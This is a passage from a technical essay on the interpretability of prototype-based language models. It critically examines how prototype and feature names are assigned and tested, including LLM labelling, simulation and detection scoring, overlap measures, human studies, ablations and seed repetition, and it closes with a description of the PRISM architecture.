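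The compromise is less certain, because an average of two meanings can preserve both. The average of (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (5, 5), whose first entry still measures "women" and whose second still measures "Auckland". A later layer can extract either with one multiplication. Information is lost when the vectors lie along the same line, as when 10 and −10 average to zero. Vectors of 256 numbers can point in 256 directions at right angles to one another, and in many more that are nearly at right angles.

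Ordinary word vectors already combine meanings in this way. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) showed that the vector of an ambiguous word is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. They recovered approximate sense vectors using sparse coding, which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary. The more a channel averages together, the fainter each part becomes and the more the parts interfere, which limits how accurately they can be recovered.

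Averaging can also lose information about which features belong together. Suppose an object's vector is the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape. A red square and a green circle then have the same average as a red circle and a green square. Putting the two objects in separate channels solves the problem, and this is the strongest argument for specialisation. But the model could separate them by colour, shape, or any other rule that distinguishes them. It could also keep one channel and give "red square" its own direction.

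If mixing meanings did serious damage, a model with fewer channels should predict much worse. Yordanov and colleagues tested this on a small six-layer version with 256-token texts. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 90 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 90 equally likely tokens.

| Channels per layer | Perplexity (lower is better) | Training steps per second |
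|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.9 | 116 |
| 32 | 94.0 | 89 |
| 64 | 93.5 | 60 |

Cutting the number of channels from 32 to 16 means each one has to carry about twice as much, but it raised perplexity by only 2%. The difference between 32 and 64 channels is too small to mean much, because the default 32-channel model scored from 93.8 to 94.5 in the study's other comparisons. Channels in this model evidently could hold more than one thing without much harm. The result isn't decisive, because a larger model might have more meanings to keep apart.

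Nothing in the training objective rewards a channel for matching a word, so even strong pressure to specialise would not push channels towards human categories. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar gate, the router, which sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), researchers have long disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or in surface syntax. Its own analysis suggests that they specialise in narrow tasks. *RouterInterp* (2026) tested whether experts match the sources that make up the Pile, a large text collection, and found that most experts received text from each source roughly in proportion to the source's size. The experts may still have specialised in features that occur across several sources.

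*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes the design closest to prototypes, a router that compares each token with learned vectors. Experts in one layer came to specialise in themes such as weather and education, but the paper attributes this to the training recipe, not the type of router. It is therefore risky to credit the prototypes alone for any specialisation in the Prototype Transformer.

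### What the prototype selects and what the channel carries

A prototype's name describes the write gate's shares, $w_{jk}$, but later tokens receive the channel's contents, $c_{ik}$. In their lay summary, Yordanov and colleagues call prototypes "shared concept channels", which makes the gate's selection and the channel's contents sound like the same thing.

The vector that a token adds to a channel depends on the matrix $V$, which is the same for every channel and has no link to the prototype. This added vector can include any information in the token's own vector. In layers 0 and 1, the model also blends each added vector with those of the four preceding tokens, so if "women" enters a channel strongly in "Auckland women", some information about Auckland goes in with it. In deeper layers, a token's vector already contains context from the layers below.

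A channel is also never empty once the text has begun. Even in a text that doesn't mention women, every token has a tiny share in the "women" channel. If two tokens have shares of 0.001 and 0.002, dividing by the total gives them weights of one third and two thirds (ignoring the time discount), the same as for shares of 0.3 and 0.6. The average can therefore be as large as in a text that does mention women, so its size doesn't show whether the text mentions them. The read gate's shares depend only on the current token and the prototypes, not on what the channel holds.

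For a given token, the selection depends only on the differences between the layer's prototypes. Adding the same vector to all of them changes every score for that token by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the change. In the two-channel example, adding (5, 5) to both gives prototypes (7, 5) and (5, 7). The scores for "women" become 7 and 5, and its share in channel 1 is still 0.88. But the cosine similarity between "women" and $P_1$ drops from 1 to 0.81, and its similarity with $P_2$ rises from 0 to 0.58. Naming a prototype by listing the words closest to it could therefore give different answers for two models that behave identically.

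In mixture-of-experts models, selection and contents can differ in practice. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the features associated with each expert, and a language model to describe them. For most experts, the descriptions centred on a few themes, such as Java and Android programming. Lists of the tokens routed to an expert contained mostly function words and missed some of these themes.

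Yordanov and colleagues ran one experiment that held the selection fixed while letting the contents vary. They took 3,500 pairs of sentences with small changes in wording, such as "He was happy" and "He was glad", and compared the model's next-token predictions for each pair. They then forced the gates to use the first sentence's shares on the second. If routing caused the difference in predictions, this should have brought the predictions closer. For five of the seven kinds of change, the predictions moved closer in about 50 to 60% of pairs, and the average effect was sometimes slightly negative.

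The Prototype Transformer paper concludes that prototypes contribute to the model's stability under rewording, but the result is so close to even odds that it supports this only weakly. The paper interprets negative values as suggesting that the skip-connections matter more than the routing. Even with the routing fixed, the vectors entering the channels still differed between the two sentences, so the channels may have carried much of the difference.

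The model hardly needs the channels for information about the current token. Each channel's average excludes position $i$, so within a layer the current token affects its own output through the skip-connection and the feed-forward network, and by determining what is read from the channels. For instance, the model could raise the probability of "Zealand" after "New" without using any channel.

### What the narrow channels cost

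Yordanov and colleagues compared the Prototype Transformer with a LLaMA-style transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and DeltaNet (which uses a linear form of attention that requires less computation). Like the Prototype Transformer, Mamba and DeltaNet compress the past into a memory of fixed size. The table gives perplexity on test data, where lower is better. The larger models have twice as many layers and vectors twice as long, and were trained on about 19 times as much data.

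| Text length | LLaMA-style transformer | Mamba | DeltaNet | Prototype Transformer | Prototype Transformer, 64 channels | Prototype Transformer, vectors twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 78.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 97.2 |
| 512 tokens | 70.4 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 84.8 | 83.2 | 82.0 |
| 1,024 tokens | 65.3 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 79.1 | 73.7 |
| 2,048 tokens | 63.6 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 73.0 |
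| 512 tokens, larger models | 25.8 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 29.5 | – | – |

At the larger size, the Prototype Transformer's perplexity is 14% higher than the LLaMA-style model's and 11% higher than Mamba's, but lower than DeltaNet's. The models rank in the same order on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, where the LLaMA-style model averages 71.6, Mamba 68.6, the Prototype Transformer 67.6 and DeltaNet 64.5. Yordanov and colleagues report that the Prototype Transformer beat the LLaMA-style model at generating text when a small language model judged their outputs on 100 prompts. The published samples give little reason for confidence in any of the four models. In one, the Prototype Transformer repeats the false claim that prostate cancer "is the most common cancer in men and women".

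The channels reduce the computation needed to process long texts. The model only updates two running totals per channel, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. In speed tests, it became faster than the LLaMA-style model at about 32,000 tokens, though DeltaNet was ten times faster than either at that length.

The Prototype Transformer gains less from longer text than the LLaMA-style model does, which limits the value of its efficient processing. Between 256 and 2,048 tokens, the LLaMA-style model's perplexity fell by 19%, while the Prototype Transformer's fell by 10% and stopped improving after 1,024. This is a familiar weakness of compressed memories. *Lattice* (2025) notes that a fixed number of memory slots limits a model's understanding of distant context, and *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024)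 found that linear attention either recalled less than standard attention or still required a lot of computation. Fixed size can't be the whole explanation, because DeltaNet's memory is also fixed in size, yet it matched the Prototype Transformer at 256 tokens and was 13 points better at 2,048.

Yordanov and colleagues suspect that halving the length of the vectors that enter the channels was a mistake. At 256 tokens, it did no harm (a perplexity of 94.5, against 95.2 at full length) and made the model 59% faster. At 2,048 tokens, however, longer vectors helped far more than extra channels. Longer vectors also enlarge the rest of the network, which could explain some of the gain, but the result is what one would expect if channels hold many pieces of information at once in different directions.

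Latte shows how designers might recover the lost performance. With channels alone, an improved version had a perplexity of 21.6, compared with 17.2 for a standard transformer. Dolga and colleagues reduced it to 20.0 by letting the gates depend on preceding tokens, and to 17.6 by adding ordinary attention over the nearest 128 tokens. Both changes would make a channel harder to interpret, because a gate that responds to context is harder to describe with one word and the added attention lets information bypass the channels.

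### When the routing collapses

Channels don't necessarily divide the work evenly. In early versions of the Prototype Transformer, layer 0, which receives the token vectors before any other layer has processed them, tended to send a large part of its input to a single channel. Yordanov and colleagues introduced three measures to prevent this. In layer 0 they use the same shares for reading and writing, and they start the temperature at 3.0 instead of 1.0. In layers 0 and 1 they add the blending of neighbouring tokens. (They call the higher temperature "sharper", but in their published equation it makes the shares more even.)

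They tested the measures by removing them from a six-layer model, using one random starting point and three passes through the data:

| Version | Largest channel's share in layer 0 | Alpha gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three measures | 7.9% | 0.67 | 133.3 |
| Without shared reading and writing | 8.2% | 0.66 | 133.4 |
| With the temperature starting at 1.0 | 8.8% | 0.65 | 133.6 |
| Without blending | 17.7% | 0.35 | 145.7 |
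| None of the measures | 37.3% | 0.26 | 149.9 |

Without the measures against collapse, one channel took 37%, compared with about 3% each if the 32 channels had shared evenly, so the bottleneck alone had not made the channels specialise properly. Training did not prevent the collapse, even though it hurt prediction. Blending made by far the largest difference, and it changes what enters the channels without directly altering the gates. A single token's vector may contain too little information at this stage for careful routing to be worthwhile.

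The alpha gate, which scales what the channels contribute to the next step, also fell from 0.67 to 0.26. As the routing deteriorated, the network relied less on the channels and more on the skip connection around them.

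## How a prototype is named and the name is tested

A name such as "women", based on a few inputs that activate a prototype, is a prediction about all the other inputs. Researchers check that prediction in seven main ways. A prototype can do well on most of them even if its name is wrong for most of the inputs that activate it.

### An example with 10,000 sentences

Suppose 200 of 10,000 sentences are about women. A prototype fires on 500 sentences, 180 of them about women. The other 320 might be about hospitals and schools and not mention women.

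| | Concerns women | Doesn't concern women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype fires | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Prototype stays silent | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of sentences about women on which the prototype fires: 180/200, or 90%. Precision is the share of firings that concern women: 180/500, or 36%. (Papers that treat the label as a prediction of when the prototype fires swap the two terms, so the label "women" would have a precision of 90% and a recall of 36%.)

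Other common measures give this prototype high scores even though most of the sentences it fires on are not about women. Balanced accuracy is 93.4%, the average of its success rates on sentences about women (90%) and on all other sentences (96.7%). Plain accuracy is 96.6%, although a prototype that never fired would reach 98%. Sentences about women are so rare that the 3.3% of other sentences on which the prototype wrongly fires, 320 in total, outnumber them.

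Researchers also have some choice in what counts as firing. In the Prototype Transformer, every token has some share in every channel, so they have to set a threshold. Suppose 200 sentences concerned women. If only the ten sentences that activated a channel most strongly counted, and all ten concerned women, precision would be 100% and recall 5%.

### Reading the strongest activations

The simplest test is to run a large collection of texts or images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the prototype, examine the highest-ranked ones, and guess what theme they share. Yordanov and colleagues found their "female" and "male" prototypes this way, ranking sequences by their total activation at the write gate.

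If the ten strongest sentences in the example all concern women, the name fits the top 2% of the firings, but this is little evidence that it fits the remaining 98%. Ten firings picked at random would take no longer to read and would immediately show that the name is bad. On average, three or four of them would concern women, and the chance that all ten would is below one in 25,000.

Sampling also has drawbacks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to label each feature, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, from 40 snippets of text. Labels written from the snippets that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responded to. Labels written from random snippets covered more but sometimes missed the strongest cases. Sampling evenly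 from each tenth of the activation range could produce labels too broad to mean much.

The way an image prototype is displayed can also mislead. Many prototype-based image classifiers draw a rectangle around the active region. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) show a case where the activation was on the background but the rectangle included part of the subject. They outlined the strongly activated area instead.

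### Letting a language model propose and score a label

Reading the top sentences of hundreds of prototypes is tedious, so researchers increasingly have a language model do it. For PRISM, Ley and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the tokens whose scores each prototype raises most and summaries of the contexts that activate it strongly. Claude returned a short name and description for each, which Ley and colleagues treat only as lightweight summaries of surface behaviour.

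Yordanov and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score prototypes as well as name them. They gave it a prototype's ten strongest sequences and the most active tokens in each. It named the main theme, rated from 1 to 10 how clearly that theme stood apart from others and how many of the sequences contained it, and counted the unrelated themes.

Such ratings mean little without a null baseline, the score that material with no learned structure would get. Yordanov and colleagues put 384 sets of ten random web sentences through the same procedure. The average ratings were 3.2 for separation and 4.0 for coverage, with 7.0 themes per set. A coverage rating of 4 is therefore not evidence that sentences share a concept, since GPT-5.1 gave random sentences the same average rating. The real prototypes averaged 7.9, so their strongest sentences have more in common than random ones.

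Random sentences are an easy baseline to beat. Even an untrained vector tends to rank similar sentences at the top, because similar tokens have similar embeddings. A harder baseline would rank the same texts with random prototypes or an untrained network. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that two recent studies found that sparse autoencoders with random feature directions, or trained on transformers with random weights, score close to properly trained ones.

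A high rating supports the claim that the strongest examples belong together and that a phrase can describe them. The prototype in the worked example would get full marks for coverage. GPT-5.1 would see the same ten sentences as a human reader, and it would judge the label on the same evidence it had used to write the label.

### Predicting activations from the label alone

A stricter test gives a language model, the scorer, the label and some text that was not used to write it, and has the scorer predict the activations on that text. In simulation scoring, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an early version. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of a feature's 20 strongest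 fragments, and GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on a mixture of strong and random fragments. The mixture was a compromise, because the test used only 640 tokens per feature and a random sample that small would rarely contain a strong activation.

Detection scoring is simpler because the scorer only has to say whether a whole passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend treating a label as a classifier that should separate activating passages from the rest. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A label that describes the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

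In the worked example, assume that the scorer recognises every sentence about women. If researchers draw the activating sentences at random from all 500 firings, the scorer gets 36% of them right and 99.8% of the silent sentences right. Its balanced accuracy is then 68%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If they draw the activating sentences from the top of the ranking, balanced accuracy is almost 100%. The earlier figure of 93% came from grouping sentences by topic instead of by whether the prototype fired. The same prototype and label can therefore score 68%, 93% or almost 100%, depending on how researchers pick the sentences.

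Labels can also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every use of "stop" still got a high simulation score. Random text contains few other uses of "stop", so the test included few cases where the label was wrong. Near misses, such as "bus stop", would have shown that the label was too broad.

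The way researchers build test items can also reveal the answers. Chen examined stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating snippets and 1.9 in the activating ones. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the labels. That rule needed to know how many marks the non-activating snippets carried, but a version without this information still scored higher than the language models on another 500 features, with 90.2% compared with 84.4%.

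Simulation scores had a similar flaw. The software had cut most activating snippets around their strongest token, so 91% of them peaked in the exact middle. Predicting an activation in the middle of every snippet, without using a label, gave an average correlation of 0.73.

This doesn't prove that the language models used the cues. When Chen evened out the marks, one scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and a planned test did not show that the cues had changed how features ranked. But a high score isn't evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label scores higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score beside every label's score, cutting passages at random positions, and marking activating and non-activating passages in the same way.

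Another control is to give each feature a different feature's label. This is probably the most useful control, because it also shows whether the labels tell the features apart. A vague label such as "common words in news reports" might fit dozens of features equally well. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev achieved an average correlation of 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones.

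### Comparing a prototype with annotated categories

Some datasets come with categories that people have already marked, which makes it possible to do without a language model. The inputs are the prototype's activations and the human annotations, and the output is a measure of overlap. Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Network Dissection, in 2017. It compares the image regions that activate a unit most strongly with outlines of more than a thousand objects, parts, materials and colours. The measure is the area that the two have in common, divided by the area that either covers:

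$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap M|}{|A\cup M|}$$

Here $A$ is the active region and $M$ is the annotated one. If we count sentences instead of pixels, the prototype in the example scores 180/520 = 0.35. Network Dissection calls a unit a detector for its best-matching category once the score exceeds 0.04, so a unit can be named after a category it matches very loosely. With over a thousand categories, some will also match by chance, so a fair baseline would choose the best match for random units from the same categories.

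*Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) uses a more lenient measure for the parts of birds. It divides the shared area by the size of the part alone, $|A\cap M|/|M|$, and assigns a prototype to every part for which the result exceeds 0.2. Its coverage score combines the share of prototypes that have at least one part with the share of parts that have at least one prototype. Dividing by the size of the part avoids penalizing small parts such as beaks, but a prototype that activates over the entire bird scores 1 for every part. For the "women" prototype, the same formula gives 180/200 = 0.9 because it leaves out the 320 wrong firings.

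Purity is the share of a prototype's activations that fall on the same annotated part, which makes it a form of precision. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists it among the ways to check that a prototype stands for one thing. In the example, purity would be 36% over all the firings and 100% over only the ten strongest.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares such measures by taking an idealised neuron that matches a concept perfectly and then corrupting the annotations, either by removing half of the correct ones or by adding as many wrong ones as there are correct ones. A good measure should drop in both cases, but precision and recall each drop in only one. The F1 score, which combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, loses a third in both. Accuracy hardly changes when the concept is rare. If one item in 100 has the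 concept, for example, removing half of the annotations lowers accuracy by 0.005. The "women" prototype has an F1 score of 0.51, which is a much better warning of a poor match than its balanced accuracy of 93%.

Retrieval tests use annotations differently. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes each annotated region, such as a wheel, by counting the concepts its model assigns within it. It then checks whether the region with the most similar counts in another image shows the same part. A search based only on which parts tend to occur together was right 44% of the time, which is the baseline to beat. Success shows that the concepts jointly identify parts, but a single concept could still lack a clear meaning because the counts combine several.

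Annotations can only confirm names that are on the list. If a prototype responds to something that nobody annotated, it may be named after the nearest listed category. The one-to-one matching of artificial words to concepts has the same limitation.

### Asking people to choose

People can judge prototypes directly, but Davoodi and colleagues point out that ratings on a fine-grained scale are unreliable when people don't agree on what each point means. They instead showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two prototypes from different methods and asked which was better. Workers first had to pass a qualification test. Each batch of ten pairs included two with answers the researchers had set in advance, and anyone who failed those was excluded from the results.

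Comparing pairs shows which method people prefer, but both prototypes in a pair could be bad. The instructions also told workers that a good patch contains relevant, identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. A prototype that lies on the background would therefore lose the comparison even if the classifier uses it.

Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people which of four regions in a new image corresponded to a prototype. For the best of three methods, people chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If people either recognised the region or guessed at random, they recognised it about 59% of the time. The difficulty depends on the wrong options, because it is easier to tell a wheel from three patches of sky than from three other round objects.

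In a similar test with sentences, people would see the ten strongest sentences from the worked example and then pick which of four new sentences also activates the prototype. If the correct sentence is drawn at random from those that activate the prototype, it concerns women 36% of the time, and people would pick it. Otherwise they would have to guess, so they would be right about 52% of the time overall (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.25). That is more than twice the 25% expected by chance, so the result could be mistaken for success even though the name is wrong for nearly two thirds of the activations.

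Nauta and Seifert also recommend intruder detection. People see several examples that activate a prototype and one that doesn't, and try to find the odd one out. If they can, the examples belong together, which supports coherence. But they may not have a word for what the examples share, because people can often match a pattern they would struggle to describe. To test nameability, one group could name the prototype from some of its examples, and a second group could use those names to sort new examples. It would also help to measure the share of people who choose the same name, as in the research on colour words.

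Nauta and Seifert also discuss simulatability studies, in which people see an input and the model's explanation and predict the model's answer. These studies come closer to testing whether people can use an explanation. In one study of image classifiers that Nauta and Seifert review, people predicted fewer than half of the answers correctly.

### Switching the prototype off

The tests described so far concern what activates a prototype. Researchers test whether the model uses a prototype by changing it and watching the output. Yordanov and colleagues replaced individual prototypes with random numbers, or closed one of the prototypes' gates, and measured how the probability of a chosen word, such as "women", changed in particular sentences.

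Any damage to a network can alter its predictions, so researchers need controls to interpret a drop in the probability of "women". They can damage a different channel in the same way, using a control prototype, and compare the results. They can also check control words after damaging the original channel. If "hospital" and "people" become less likely too, the channel does something more general than its name suggests. Yordanov and colleagues used one gender-neutral control prototype. Instead of control words, they checked the perplexity of the whole sequence, which hardly changed. That rules out general damage to the model's predictions, but perplexity averages over all the words in a sentence and could miss a large effect on a few related ones.

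A single control is also weak evidence, because researchers may happen to pick a channel that does very little. When Yordanov and colleagues closed the "male" prototype's write gate, the probability of "women" in one sentence rose by 17%, and closing the "female" prototype's write gate lowered it by about as much. They interpret this as competition between opposing concepts, but disturbing any busy channel might have a similar effect. Repeating the ablation for all 32 prototypes in the layer would show how unusual these two are.

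These percentages are relative, so they can give a false impression of size. In the sentence with the largest fall, the probability of "women" dropped by 16.6%, but only from 3.2% to 2.7%. In another sentence, the probability of "girls" dropped by just 3.5%, from 38.3% to 37.0%. That drop of 1.3 percentage points is more than twice the drop for "women". Absolute changes can mislead too, since a rare word could lose half its probability and move by only 0.1 percentage points. Readers need the starting probability and both the relative and absolute changes.

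The choice of sentences matters at least as much. Yordanov and colleagues tested "women" and "girls" on seven sentences. One was the sentence that had excited the "female" prototype most strongly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the other six to resemble it. In five of the seven, "women" had a starting probability of at least 1%, the minimum the researchers required. The average change across those five was a fall of 3.1%, but without the original sentence it was a rise of 0.2%.

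Picking results after seeing them exaggerates effects further. Yordanov and colleagues also ablated a prototype that responds most strongly to pandemic-related terms. Their summary highlights the largest fall for each concept, which for the word "COVID" is 22%. The same intervention in the same model raised the probability of "COVID" by 27% in a different sentence. If an ablation had no consistent effect and only scattered the probabilities with a standard deviation of 5%, the largest fall among 16 sentences would still average about 9%. If researchers fix the sentences, the target words and the summary measure before running the ablation, a large result can't come from choosing the most extreme case afterwards.

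Intervention scoring avoids the need to choose target words. Paulo and colleagues let the model write text with and without a change to one feature, and measured how much more likely a second language model finds the label after reading the altered text:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{altered text})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\text{label}\mid\text{normal text})\right]$$

The comparison uses only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a few words, which are easy to label. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but no simple description fitted the inputs that activated it, and its detection score was 0.6. A channel's effect can therefore have a good name even when the inputs that activate it do not.

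In the worked example, switching off the prototype might well make "women" less likely in sentences about women. The researchers would discover the problem only if they already suspected words such as "hospital" and "school" and included them among the controls. They would learn which words to include by reading a random sample of the firings.

### Training again with another random seed

Networks start from random numbers, so a prototype might appear only because of one particular starting point. To check, researchers can retrain the network with different random seeds and look for the same concept. Yordanov and colleagues did this for "COVID". In each of three models, they found a prototype that responded most strongly to pandemic-related terms, in layers 1, 7 and 6 respectively.

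This suggests that the concept comes from the data and the architecture rather than luck. But each model has 384 prototypes, so someone who searches them all for a common topic has a good chance of finding a match. A fairer comparison would match prototypes across models by their activations on the same texts and report how many had no match. Nauta and Seifert recommend comparing explanations across different starting points and different orders of the training data.

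A concept that recurs across models may not have the same effect in each. Yordanov and colleagues acknowledge that ablating the COVID prototype affected predictions quite differently in their three models. When a concept does not recur, two networks may still store the same information but divide it up differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, reports that individual features depend on the seed, while the broader subspaces they occupy reappear.

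If every model learns the same mixture of women, hospitals and schools, repetition can't reveal the error in the worked example, because all three models will make it.

### How reliable automatic labels are

Automatic scores are much less stable than their averages suggest. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The table shows the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means the change made no difference, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything below 0.5 poor.

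| What changed | Detection (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation (Pythia / Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia / Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| The random sample of activating examples | 0.18 / 0.07 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| The collection of texts | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 |

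Rewording a label had little effect on detection and simulation scores, but drawing a new sample of examples changed the scores of individual features a lot. The ten features with the best detection scores on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Some differences between text collections are legitimate, since a feature for programming code will look different on Wikipedia, but that can't explain the differences between two samples of the same collection. Average scores changed much less, so an average over hundreds of prototypes is more reliable than the score of any one of them. Fuzzing looks too unstable to rely on by itself.

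Comparisons with human judgement are mixed. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common, compared with about 55 expected by chance. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists accepted only 36% of the model's choices. A language model therefore seems useful for drawing up a shortlist, but people still need to check it.

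*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is more encouraging. For two features of an image model, the language model Gemma explained and predicted activations better than human participants, although it worked from captions rather than images. Most participants also recognised the two concepts, branches and water, but found it harder to predict the activations than to name the concepts. Two features are far too few for a general conclusion.

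Agreement between language models provides weaker support. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), Claude 3 Opus relabelled 200 features that GPT-4 had already sorted into categories, and the two agreed strongly. The study warns that this agreement can't rule out a shared bias. For instance, two models shown the ten strongest sentences from the worked example would both answer "women".

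Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) report the least favourable result in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, checking whether each neuron fired on all and only the texts that referred to the concept, and whether changing the neuron altered how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. Newer models may write better labels, and prototypes may be easier to label than neurons. But a prototype's name has to pass both tests if people are going to rely on it to edit a model.

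The table shows which of the four claims each test can support and whether that test would expose the bad name in the worked example.

| Test | Specialisation | Coherence | Nameability | Use | Exposes the bad name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the strongest activations | Weakly, by comparing channels | For the strongest cases only | Suggests a name | No | No, unless readers also sample weaker firings |
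| Language model's label and rating, with a null baseline | Weakly | For the strongest cases only | Suggests a name | No | No |
| Predicting unseen activations from the label | Yes, with shuffled labels as a control | Yes, if examples come from all firings | Yes | No | Yes with random firings (68%), no with the strongest |
| Overlap with annotated categories | Yes, by comparing channels | Yes, if the measure includes precision | For listed categories only | No | Yes with precision or F1, no with recall or balanced accuracy |
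| Forced choice by people | No | Yes | Only if people write or apply names | No | Partly (52% looks good against 25%) |
| Ablation with control prototypes and words | Partly, if effects differ between channels | No | No | Yes | Only with the right control words |
| Repetition across seeds | Shows whether it recurs | Shows whether it recurs | Shows whether it recurs | Only if researchers repeat the ablation | No |

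## Nameable units in language models without a narrow channel

If narrow channels make a network's units nameable, people should struggle to name the units of models without them. PRISM has thousands of prototypes and a path that bypasses all of them. A sparse autoencoder adds a very wide layer to an already trained model. Ordinary neurons have no added constraint, and for years many researchers considered them too entangled to interpret.

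### How PRISM forms a prediction

PRISM keeps the layers of a standard transformer and changes only the last step, where it splits the final vector $z$ into two parts. The first, $\hat z$, is the sum of the most similar prototypes, weighted by their cosine similarity. The second is the remainder, $r=z-\hat z$. Ley and colleagues used banks of 512 to 16,384 prototypes and usually kept 16 active in their small experiments.

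Suppose $z$ is (3, 4) and the model keeps one prototype, (4, 3). The similarity is 0.96, so the sum is (3.84, 2.88) and the remainder is (−0.84, 1.12). Together they make (3, 4) again. With a worse prototype, (0, 5), the similarity is 0.8, the sum is (0, 4) and the remainder is (3, 0). These also make (3, 4). The same happens with any prototype, because

$$\hat z+r=\hat z+(z-\hat z)=z$$

The output step therefore receives exactly the vector it would receive in an ordinary model. PRISM's prototypes block nothing, so they are not a bottleneck in the way the Prototype Transformer's channels are. The prototypes also cancel out of the prediction, which means that, as the equations stand, success at predicting the next token can't train them. Everything they learn comes from three extra terms in the training objective:

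$$\frac{\lambda_0}{n}\sum_t\|z_t-\hat z_t\|^2-\frac{\lambda_1}{K}\sum_i\max_t a_{ti}-\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_t\max_i a_{ti}$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the similarity between token $t$ and prototype $i$ (zero if the model didn't keep that prototype), $K$ is the number of prototypes and $n$ is the number of tokens in a batch. The first term penalises a large remainder. In the example it is 1.96 for the good prototype and 9 for the bad one. The other two are clustering terms, which pull each prototype towards its most similar token and each token towards its most similar prototype.

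All three terms also train the layers that produce $z$. The network can lower these terms by moving its vectors closer to the prototypes, so PRISM influences the representation without limiting what information passes through.

### What made the prototypes specific

Ley and colleagues varied the strength of this pressure in models with 124 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each prototype ranks the whole vocabulary by how much it raises each token's score. To measure how specific the prototypes were, they averaged the correct next token's position in the rankings of the active prototypes, giving more weight to the prototypes that contributed most to that token. A low average means that the prototypes behind a prediction promote the correct token and few others.

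The standard model in the table has 1,024 prototypes, 16 of them active, and standard clustering. Each of the other rows changes one setting. The fourth column is the factor by which removing the remainder raises perplexity.

| Setting | Perplexity | Prototype's similarity to nearest token | Rise without the remainder | Average position of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.49 | 0.99 | 1.9× | 15.4 |
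| No clustering | 3.47 | 0.18 | 1.8× | 61.6 |
| Mild clustering | 3.47 | 0.94 | 1.8× | 12.8 |
| Strong clustering | 3.57 | 1.00 | 2.1× | 11.7 |
| 8 active | 3.50 | 0.99 | 2.6× | 5.3 |
| 32 active | 3.49 | 0.99 | 1.4× | 44.3 |
| 64 active | 3.48 | 0.99 | 1.2× | 43.1 |
| 512 prototypes | 3.49 | 0.99 | 1.9× | 12.1 |
| 2,048 prototypes | 3.50 | 0.96 | 1.9× | 13.9 |
| 4,096 prototypes | 3.50 | 0.82 | 1.8× | 8.1 |

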